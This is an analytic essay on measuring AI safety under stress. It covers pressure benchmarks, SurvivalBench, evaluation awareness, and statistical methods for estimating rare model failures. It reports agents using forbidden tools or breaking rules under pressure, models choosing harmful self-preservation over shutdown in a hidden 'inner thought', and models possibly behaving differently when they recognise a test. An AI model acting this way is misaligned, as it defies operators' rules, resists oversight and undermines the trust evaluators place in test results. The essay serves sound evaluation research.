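The first column of the table covers one round, and the second covers that round plus up to 12 more, so the second figure would be higher even if the pressure messages had no effect. An agent with a constant 5% chance per round of using the forbidden tool would use it at least once in 46% of 12-round runs (1 − 0.95¹²).

GPT-4o's results closely match a constant risk per round. A risk of 4.7% over 13 rounds gives a total of 46.5%, and the actual total is 46.1%. For o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, the same calculation gives 25%, 38% and 65%, all far above the actual totals. Gemini 2.0 Flash is the only one of the 12 models whose total is clearly higher than a constant risk would produce (77.8% against 39%).

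A total can be below the constant-risk figure even if pressure didn't make a model safer, because scenarios differ. Those in which the model is most inclined to use the forbidden tool end early, leaving those in which it is less inclined to. Suppose the risk per round is 10% in half the scenarios and zero in the rest. The model would use the tool in 5% of scenarios in the first round and in a total of 37% after 13 rounds, compared with 49% if every scenario had a 5% risk per round.

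The risk of failure in each round among the runs still going is more informative, and it can be calculated from the published shares of failures by round. For GPT-4o, the risk was about 4% in the opening round, 11% after the first pressure message, and between 2% and 6% in every later round. The later messages were much more severe, but there is no sign that they had more effect. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the risk rose from 4% to between 26% and 29% in each of the next three rounds. For o4-mini, it fell from 7% to about 2%. The most susceptible scenarios fail early and drop out, which lowers the risk in later rounds, so the rises are stronger evidence than the falls. Something about the pressure rounds made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to use the forbidden tool.

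Something other than the pressure in the messages may lead the agent to make forbidden calls. By the time the first message arrives, the agent has usually gathered the information it needs and seen the safe tool fail. A new message also restarts an agent that had given up. GPT-4o gave up in 52% of rounds, and over 90% of its forbidden calls came immediately after a pressure message. Sehwag and colleagues interpret this timing as a sudden collapse of safety under pressure, but a polite request for an update might have restarted the agent too.

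The benchmark's messages are fixed in advance, so they can't adapt to a model's weaknesses, and the team ran the whole evaluation three times with similar results. However, the main comparison lacks a control run with the same number of rounds, the same failing tool and neutral messages. The scenario files already contain some neutral messages, which would be a starting point.

The final scores also come from an unusual situation in which only the forbidden tool works. They don't measure how often a model would choose that tool if the safe one worked, or if the agent could stop after reporting the fault.

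Sehwag and colleagues also report each model's "resilience", the average round in which it used the forbidden tool. The average excludes runs in which the model never used the tool, which were 88% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4 and 54% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's higher score, 5.8 against 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4, therefore doesn't show that it is safer.

### How wording changes the result

The comparison of tool names is better controlled, because both versions have the same rounds and the same pressure. For the refund assistant, this would mean renaming a tool from "force unapproved refund" to "quick refund" while the instructions still forbade its use. Giving the tool a harmless name raised o4-mini's score from 15.8% to 59.3% overall, and from about 7% to 33% in the opening round, before any pressure message. The new name therefore had a larger effect on o4-mini than all 12 pressure messages had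 under the old name. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score, by contrast, rose sharply during the pressure rounds but barely changed with the new name.

Sehwag and colleagues take this as evidence that some models respond to alarming words more than to the consequences of an action. The instructions warned against the tool under both names, which supports that reading. But the effect may not come from the name alone, because the scenario files also contain separate harmful-sounding and neutral descriptions of each tool.

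Lu and colleagues found an even larger wording effect with SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system has to choose between accepting its own shutdown and doing something harmful to avoid it. The prompt asks for two "thoughts", each with a choice. The model is told that users will see the superficial thought, while the inner thought stays hidden and guides what it really does. These are the percentages of scenarios in which some of the models made the harmful choice:

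| Model | In the superficial thought | In the inner thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 25.3% | 1.3% |

Lu and colleagues treat the inner thought as revealing reasoning that the model normally conceals. Another explanation is that asking for both a public thought and a secret one suggests a story in which the two differ. The last row fits this explanation better, since a hidden drive for self-preservation should not make the secret choice safer than the public one. Neither column measures what a model would do with real tools, but the table does show that the label on an answer can change an alignment test result by more than 90 percentage points. Sampling noise can't explain this gap, since repeated evaluations of GPT-5-Chat differed by only a fraction of a point.

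The label raised the rate of harmful choices in some models and lowered it in others, so an average over many models would understate its effect. A tester who rewords an alignment test should also rerun the original wording, because results vary by chance even when the prompt stays the same. If a behaviour occurs in half of runs, two sets of 20 runs of the same prompt differ by about 13 percentage points on average.

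### Complying, deviating and escalating

*GAIN* (Kawarada, Watanabe and Murakami, 2026) avoids the problem of repeated opportunities by asking the model for a single decision. Each of its 200 workplace situations has a business goal and a rule that conflicts with it. In one, a large customer will cancel its contract unless the company builds a custom feature, which the rules forbid. Every situation appears once without pressure and five more times, each with a different kind of pressure added. The model can comply with the rule, deviate from it or escalate the decision to a superior.

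Seven people also judged each version. Without pressure, they complied in 71.8% of cases and deviated in 10.9%. Under pressure, compliance fell to between 42% and 52%, depending on the kind of pressure. People deviated most (33.4%) when a superior or colleague encouraged it. Each figure is based on over a thousand decisions, so chance does not plausibly explain the drop.

Without pressure, the models made very different choices. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss complied in 65% to 71% of cases, much like people, while Gemma 3, Qwen-3 and Phi-4 deviated in 68% to 76% and GPT-4.1-mini escalated in 79.8%. Under pressure, GPT-5's escalation rate rose from 31.3% to between 54% and 72%. Its choices therefore shifted by a total variation distance of at least 0.23, although it may have broken hardly any more rules. A score that counted only deviations would miss most of this shift, which could matter a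 great deal to a company with too few supervisors to answer all the escalations.

An offer of personal gain, such as a bonus or promotion, nearly doubled people's deviation rate to 20.1% but lowered the models' rates. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss deviated in only 0.6% to 4.0% of these cases, and Gemma 3 and Qwen-3 deviated less than they had without pressure. The evidence of a reduction is weak for GPT-5, because it can't have deviated in more than about 4% of cases without pressure. It is more convincing for Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, whose rates could have risen or fallen substantially. Kawarada and colleagues suggest that safety training discourages self-serving choices. A bonus may also have little value for a model that is only playing an employee.

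GAIN's pressures often add relevant facts. In the custom-feature example, an executive authorises an exception and accepts full responsibility, which may make deviating the right decision. People agreed on what to do only slightly more than chance (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the benchmark measures how decisions change instead of scoring them as right or wrong. To count violations, a shop would have to write pressures that don't change what the rule requires. GAIN also has no version with neutral text of the same length as the pressure, like the weather sentence in the earlier refund example.

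A model can also follow every rule yet leave out something its user needs to know. If the order look-up fails and the refund assistant declines a late request without mentioning the failure, the run is still scored as correct for accuracy, so the tester needs a separate behaviour score for whether the assistant reported the failure.

### Pressure that arises during a task

GAIN applies pressure through statements in the prompt, but an agent can also come under pressure because its work is going badly. Jiang and Tang (2026) call this "agentic pressure" in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*. They define it as a situation in which an agent runs out of permitted options as the consequences of failure become more serious, and they state that the term does not describe a psychological state.

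The first experiment tested the effect of operational pressure in a travel-planning benchmark by extending tasks to more than 50 steps or making the tools unreliable. Both changes lowered the share of constraints that the agents satisfied. The agents received no messages telling them to hurry, so the effect came from the task itself. But the experiment can't show whether the agents chose to violate constraints or were less able to satisfy them, since an agent that has lost track of a budget after 50 steps also fails the check.

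The main experiments set a rule against the user's goal. In one example, an agent has to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using flights, and the fastest train arrives five hours late. These are the results for the five models without any added safeguards:

| Model | Rule checks passed, low to high pressure | Goals achieved, low to high pressure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% to 54.5% | 60.9% to 69.0% |
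| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% to 39.7% | 48.1% to 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% to 46.8% | 66.3% to 58.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% to 32.8% | 12.2% to 11.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% to 32.2% | 13.1% to 9.2% |

Jiang and Tang argue that agents strategically give up safety to achieve their goals. GPT-4o's results fit this best, because it achieved more goals, which a merely confused agent would be unlikely to do. Llama's gain is small, and the other three models did worse on both safety and goal achievement, as would be expected if the task had become harder. GPT-4o's gain could also come partly from refusals, because the goal measure counts a justified refusal of an impossible task as a success.

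The experiments don't cleanly separate pressure that arises during a task from pressure in a message. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that they created pressure partly through text, such as statements of urgency. In the Tokyo example, the agent searched for trains, found none that were fast enough and booked a flight as an exception. When they removed the urgent wording, the agent again found no train that was fast enough, but it refused. This one case suggests that the lack of a fast enough train was not sufficient on its own to make the agent book a flight.

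In another test, the urgency and the tool failures were hidden from the part of the agent that makes the plan. Gemini 2.5 Pro's drop in rule checks shrank from 22.4 points to 12.5, but GPT-4o's shrank only from 16.6 to 14.6. The small change for GPT-4o suggests that seeing the pressure was not the main cause of its violations.

A tester can separate the two kinds of pressure by varying them independently. Suppose the refund assistant handles the same number of requests in each of four conditions, and breaks the rule at these rates:

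| | Neutral message | Threat to complain |
|---|---|---|
| Order look-up works | 2% | 6% |
| Order look-up keeps failing | 10% | 25% |

In this invented example, the threat alone adds 4 points and the failing look-up alone adds 8. Together they add 23, so 11 points come from the combination. PropensityBench measures something close to the bottom-right cell and compares it with a much shorter version of the bottom-left cell. Comparing the two cells in the top row would show whether the threat matters when the assistant has a working alternative.

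Recent models may behave very differently when a task can't be done. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised goals when a task is difficult or impossible. Without OpenAI's product safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. The results in the older studies are a poor guide to how current models respond, although a model that recognised the test could also have scored zero.

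### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it mentions this in its response. Sehwag and colleagues use the same phrase for one of their six pressures, but they mean messages saying that oversight has been reduced.

Stress tests are particularly prone to this problem because adding stress can make a scenario look artificial. In one PropensityBench run, the agent receives a message putting the chance that unauthorised actions are detected at 60%, and a later message lowers the figure to about 9%. Real managers rarely put such estimates in writing. A dozen increasingly desperate messages about one task, some from board members, might also reveal that the scenario is a test.

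Recognising a test can bias the result in either direction. Suppose stress has no direct effect on whether the refund assistant breaks the rule, but raises the share of runs in which it recognises a test from 10% to 60%. If it breaks the rule in 2% of runs when it recognises a test and 20% when it doesn't, its overall violation rate falls from 18.2% to 9.2%, and stress appears to have made it safer. If the assistant instead treats a recognised test as a game, and breaks the rule in 20% of those runs and 2% of the others, the rate rises from 3.8% to 12.8%. The tester would then report a harmful effect of pressure that might not occur with real customers.

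A tester can look for signs that a model has recognised a test by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers. OpenAI monitors full internal runs of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, including their written reasoning, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, because written reasoning can leave out important information. When Gemini 2.5 Pro made the harmful choice in its inner thought on SurvivalBench, its reasoning favoured that choice in only about 36% of cases.

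It can be misleading to compare runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't. The model may be more likely to mention a test in the strangest scenarios, and those scenarios could also change its behaviour for other reasons.

A better design varies stress and artificiality separately. The tester could write four versions of each refund request, pairing a threat or no threat with realistic or obviously invented customer records. If the threat has the same effect with both kinds of record, it is less likely that the model is reacting to recognising a test. If the effect appears only with the invented records, the tester should doubt that it would occur in real use. Adding odd but harmless messages, such as a board member asking about the weather, would show how much of the shift comes from strangeness alone.

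The tester can also measure how recognisable each version is by giving finished transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asking whether they come from a test. Asking afterwards keeps the question from affecting the behaviour under study. If the copy identifies 60% of the stressed transcripts as tests but only 10% of the unstressed ones, the two conditions aren't comparable, and the tester should rewrite the scenarios until the percentages are close. GAIN's reviewers gave its scenarios an average plausibility rating of 4.34 out of 5, but human ratings can't replace this check because a model may notice patterns that people overlook.

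Records of real use offer a check that doesn't depend on a convincing simulation. A shop could compare its assistant's decisions on real late requests with and without threats, matched by order value and days since delivery. This comparison can't prove that the threats caused a change, because customers who make threats may differ in other ways. But if the simulated threat raised violations fivefold and real threats were followed by no increase, the shop would have good reason to suspect the simulation.

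## Estimating rare failures

The threat in the refund example raised violations from 2% to 10%, a change that 100 runs of each kind can usually detect. Some failures are much rarer and much worse. Suppose that, under stress, the refund assistant puts another customer's home address in one reply in 1,000. Accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. The total variation distance is 0.001, far below the average distance of about 0.04 between two sets of 100 runs with no real difference. About 90% of samples of 100 stressed runs contain no leaked address.

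Expected loss does include the leak if the shop has assigned it a cost. At €20,000 per leak and a leak rate of 0.1%, leaks add €20 to the average cost of a request, more than five times what the threat added through improper refunds. But the tester still has to estimate that rate, and a shop with a million requests a year has reason to worry about far lower ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose the tester runs the assistant n times and sees no leak. If the true leak rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%, because any higher rate would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. Taking logarithms gives

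n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the leak rate could still be 1%, which would mean 10,000 leaks in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one leak in a million uses takes about three million clean runs. If one of the 300 runs contains a leak, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6%.

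The bound is weaker if the runs are correlated. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 requests with 10 runs each, and some requests always cause a leak while the rest never do. Ten runs of a request then carry no more information than one, so the tester has 30 observations and the bound is about 10%. If a server returns the same stored answer 300 times, the tester has only one observation.

The bound also covers only the conditions that the tester sampled, and even rewording a request can greatly change the failure rate. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests. The paraphrases were not designed to get around the tested models' safeguards. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19%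 with the most dangerous paraphrase.

Testing a single answer per request can miss harmful behaviour that repeated sampling finds. At temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. A request counts towards the larger figures even if only one of its 10,000 answers was harmful, so they don't measure how often the models give harmful answers.

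### Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing

The central idea of *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) is to repeat each prompt many times. The study used 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in the safety benchmark AIR-BENCH 2024. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B with 100 responses per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. GPT-4o mini judged every response, and anything other than a safe, coherent reply counted as a failure.

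The failure model is simple. Each response is an independent trial that fails with probability p, which depends on the model, prompt and temperature. The expected number of failures in Q uses is then Q × p. At temperature 0, the failure rates for two of the models depended strongly on the definition of failure:

| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 5.4% | 1.3% |
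| Harmful content or no clear refusal | 19.5% | 1.7% |
| Either of these, or an incoherent reply | 19.5% | 7.8% |

Under the broadest definition of failure, Gemma would fail about 19,500 times in 100,000 uses, 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS. Under the middle definition, it would fail 11 times as often. Both calculations assume that users send prompts like these 90, many of which ask for something harmful.

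Broadwater acknowledges that correlated responses would make the error margins too small. At temperature 0, the 100 responses to a prompt may be nearly identical. If each prompt either always or never failed, Gemma's 9,000 responses would amount to 90 observations, and the margin on its 19.5% rate would be about 8 percentage points instead of 0.8.

The paper mainly concludes that testing each prompt only a few times hides risk. With three responses per prompt, Gemma scored 0.978 out of 1 and GPT-OSS 0.989, so they looked almost equally safe. But the number of responses can't explain the contrast with the failure rates, because an average over three responses per prompt has the same expected value as an average over 100. The three-response scoring gave half a point for a response that did not clearly refuse. Scoring the 100-response results the same way gives Gemma 0.876 and GPT-OSS 0.924.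 Chance can't plausibly explain such large differences from the published scores, so something else, perhaps the judging, probably differed between the two evaluations.

Running each prompt many times helps find those that fail occasionally. A prompt that fails in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of passing three runs in a row, but only a 0.6% chance of passing 100 in a row.

### Accelerated testing in engineering

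The method takes its name from the testing of physical products, where engineers use severe stress to make failures happen sooner. In a common form of accelerated testing, they run electronic parts at high temperatures to predict how long the parts will last at normal ones. For many parts, the failure rate is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where T is the absolute temperature, k is Boltzmann's constant and E is an energy that depends on the failure mechanism. With a typical E of 0.7 electronvolts, a part fails about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C, so 1,000 hours of testing at 125°C are equivalent to almost nine years of use at 55°C.

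This extrapolation assumes that the same mechanism causes failures at both temperatures and that the engineer knows how its rate depends on temperature. If the solder melts at the higher temperature, the test doesn't measure how the part ages.

Broadwater's study doesn't meet this assumption, and its estimates don't depend on it. The study uses "accelerated" only to mean that repetition and stress produce evidence faster. It doesn't fit a curve relating stress to failure, and sampling temperature did not reliably increase failures. In a preliminary test on Gemma, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at 1.0. In the main study, the rate was roughly flat for three models and fell from about 8% to 3% for GPT-OSS as temperature increased. Anyone who assumed that higher temperatures cause more failures would have wrongly inferred that GPT-OSS failed less than 3% of the time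 at temperature 0. A companion paper, Broadwater (2026), *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, describes failures as increasing with temperature in the main comparison too, which conflicts with these results.

A tester can weight the results from severe conditions by how often those conditions occur in the records, instead of extrapolating. If one request in 1,000 combines a threat with a failed order look-up, and the assistant leaks an address in 10% of those cases, those cases add 0.01 percentage points to the overall leak rate. A hundred runs under those conditions are enough to estimate the 10% roughly, but showing that the other 999 requests add no more than 0.01 percentage points would take about 30,000 runs without a leak.

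### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate over the number of queries instead of the severity of stress. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test on 1,000 queries will probably not include the most dangerous query in a million, but the way risk rises among the most dangerous of the 1,000 may indicate how bad that query would be. The method has five steps:

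1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m queries, either from many responses or by calculating the probability of one specified response.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what fraction of the queries score at least that high. This is 1/m for the highest, 2/m for the next, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, ln(fraction) = aψ + b.
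5. To forecast the worst of n queries, find the score at which the line gives a fraction of 1/n, and convert it back to a probability with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many random quantities, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three families of distributions. In one, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the fraction above a high score falls in a straight line as that score rises. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores behave this way, partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training.

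For example, suppose a tester tries 1,000 refund requests, and the line passes through a leak probability of 0.01% for the top 1% of requests and 0.1% for the top 0.1%. These correspond to −ln p of 9.21 and 6.91, a ratio of 0.75. On a straight line, every further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p by 0.75 again:

| Number of requests | Leak probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% |
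| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4% |

The forecasts can also be used to calculate the chance of at least one failure among all the queries, which can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a leak, the chance of at least one leak is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used up to 100,000 generated queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. To save computation, the team measured the probability that a model would produce one specific sentence containing dangerous information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

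The new method's forecasts missed by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The new method came within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts that are too low make a model look safer than it is, and this happened 34% of the time with the new method and 72% with the bell curve. For the worst of 10,000 queries, the new method's average miss fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

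A smaller experiment was closer to real use. The team sampled at least 100 responses per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each contained a key piece of information. The forecasts were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, compared with 0.47 for assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. The task was easier because the forecasts covered at most 10,000 queries and the highest probabilities were already large enough to measure by sampling.

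The method can fail in several ways. The line depends on ten points, so a few unusual queries can tilt it, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. Queries with no failures in 100 responses have an estimated p of zero, which has no usable score. The forecasts also assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, which is doubtful if attackers adapt. Even without attackers, the test can miss a rare kind of query. If one refund request in 5,000 includes a forged approval that almost always causes a violation, a sample of 1,000 requests has an 82% chance of containing none, and a line fitted to the other requests can't predict those violations. The team tested extrapolation over no more than three orders of magnitude, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion requires six.

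Angell and colleagues also took 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used results from a random 30% to predict the highest risk among the rest. The predictions agreed well with the measured results. Nearly every request must have had rewordings in both groups, so the test shows that the method works for new wordings, but not whether it works for new kinds of request.

### Low-probability estimation

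Measuring an elicitation probability of one in a million by sampling takes millions of runs. Low-probability estimation is the problem of measuring such probabilities with far fewer. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) defined it as estimating how often randomly drawn inputs make a model produce a specified behaviour. They studied models that always choose the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Several methods from 2026 instead keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random sampling produces a failure.

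Many of these methods use importance sampling. The tester makes a modified model that fails more often, samples from it, and weights each failure by the original model's probability of producing that text divided by the modified model's. Suppose the original model leaks an address in one run in 10,000, and the modified model does so in 100 of 1,000 runs. If the original model is 1,000 times less likely to produce each of those 100 replies, the estimated leak rate is 100 × 0.001/1,000, or one in 10,000. With 1,000 runs of the original model, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no leaks.

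Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. Their method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights.

The main danger is that the modified model may fail in only some of the ways the original does. If half the original model's leaks come from quoting an old email and half from opening the wrong order, and the modified model almost never opens the wrong order, the estimate will usually be about half the true rate, and nothing in the sample would reveal the error.

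Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to prevent this by training the modified model to produce the event more often while penalising it for moving too far from the original. They tested the method on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using more than 300 events whose probabilities they could check independently, some as rare as one in a billion. For one family of events that depend on particular tokens appearing, with probabilities below one in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the training. With 128 samples on GPT-2, 95% of estimates for events this rare were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true value, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. The test events are much simpler than a harmful decision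 by an agent, and the models are small.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of rare outputs without modifying the model. The method pauses many responses partway through, groups similar ones, and copies those in sparsely filled groups. The copies share the weight of the originals, so the total probability stays the same. The estimates are correct on average however the responses are grouped, but the grouping determines how much a single estimate can vary. On one story prompt with a toxicity rate of about 1.2 in 100,000, the best grouping was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. With 14,336 responses, the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the rate. Random grouping was less efficient than plain sampling and gave an estimate of zero in 91% of attempts.

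Liu and colleagues' method has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test. When they lowered the toxicity threshold and reused the old samples, two methods that steer sampling towards the original kind of failure underestimated the new failure rate by about 60%, while most versions of their own method came within about 2% of it. A tester using their method could therefore widen the definition of a harmful reply without collecting new samples.

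*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returns to the setting with random inputs. On transformers with one to four layers, methods that search for suitable inputs often gave estimates of zero for the rarest outputs. An older method based on the model's internal activations tended to overestimate, while the paper's new method was less biased but made larger errors on some outputs. The new method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalised similarly, but the older one did better when underestimates were penalised much more. A shop estimating the risk of a personal data leak might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

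None of these methods guarantees that the true rate is below the estimate. An unbiased method is right on average, but it can return zero most of the time and occasionally a value far too high.

### Certificates over a distribution of prompts

A statistical certificate gives an upper bound on the failure rate, at a stated confidence, for prompts drawn from a stated distribution. The tester draws prompts independently from that distribution, runs the model once on each and counts the failures. If there are none, the rule of three gives the bound. The Clopper–Pearson formula, which uses exact binomial probabilities, gives the bound for any count. For example, if the model fails on 2 of 1,000 refund requests, the tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.63%.

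This guarantee requires independent draws from the stated distribution, the same version of the model and correct scoring. The prompts don't have to be equally difficult, and the failures don't have to follow any pattern. The guarantee applies to the average over that distribution, so the assistant could still fail every time on one particular prompt, and an attacker could choose that prompt.

Repeating the test until the model passes invalidates the guarantee. A model that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing a test that requires 300 clean runs. If the developer runs the full test 14 times on fresh samples and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass is about 51%.

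### When the judge makes mistakes

All these methods need something to decide whether a response is a failure, and it is often another language model. Suppose the true failure rate p is 0.1%, and the judge catches a share s = 90% of failures but also flags a share f = 1% of good responses. The rate it reports is

r = s × p + f × (1 − p) = 0.0009 + 0.00999 = 1.09%,

about 11 times the true rate. Only one flag in 12 is a real failure.

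A stress condition can raise the reported failure rate without changing the assistant's behaviour. If the judge sometimes misclassifies an apology to an angry customer as a promise of a refund, its false alarm rate might rise from 1% to 2% when customers make threats. The reported failure rate would then rise from 1.1% to 2.1%, and with enough runs the increase would be highly statistically significant.

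Solving the equation for p gives the correction

p = (r − f)/(s − f).

In the example, this is 0.00089/0.89, which recovers the true 0.1%. The correction requires estimating s and f from human-labelled responses, separately with and without stress. When failures are rare, these estimates must be very precise. If the tester estimated f at 0.9% instead of 1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. An estimate of 1.1% would make the corrected rate negative. Measuring f with a standard error of 0.05 percentage points, half the true failure rate, would take about 40,000 labelled good responses.

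Having people check everything the judge flags usually takes less work. In 100,000 runs, the judge would flag about 1,089 responses, and careful reviewers would confirm 90 of them as failures. Dividing 90 by s, the share of failures the judge catches, gives 100 failures, or 0.1%, without needing the false-positive rate f. The tester still needs s, which is hard to measure because the ten missed failures are among almost 99,000 unflagged responses. Testers can measure the judge against failures produced on purpose, although these may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

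Judge errors affect the published results too. Broadwater checked 100 of the judge's labels by hand but does not report how many were wrong. Even if none were, the rule of three would allow an error rate of up to 3%, more than twice the 1.3% of GPT-OSS responses labelled harmful. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would wrongly flag at least one answer to 63% of requests after 10,000 samples each. Their judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of requests for Olmo 3 7B, which suggests that its false alarm rate was lower than that. False alarms therefore probably don't explain most of the 74.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, unless Llama's harmless answers are harder to judge.

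Where possible, the tester should replace the judge with an exact check. A program can read the payment log to see whether the assistant issued a refund, and search each reply for addresses that belong to other customers.
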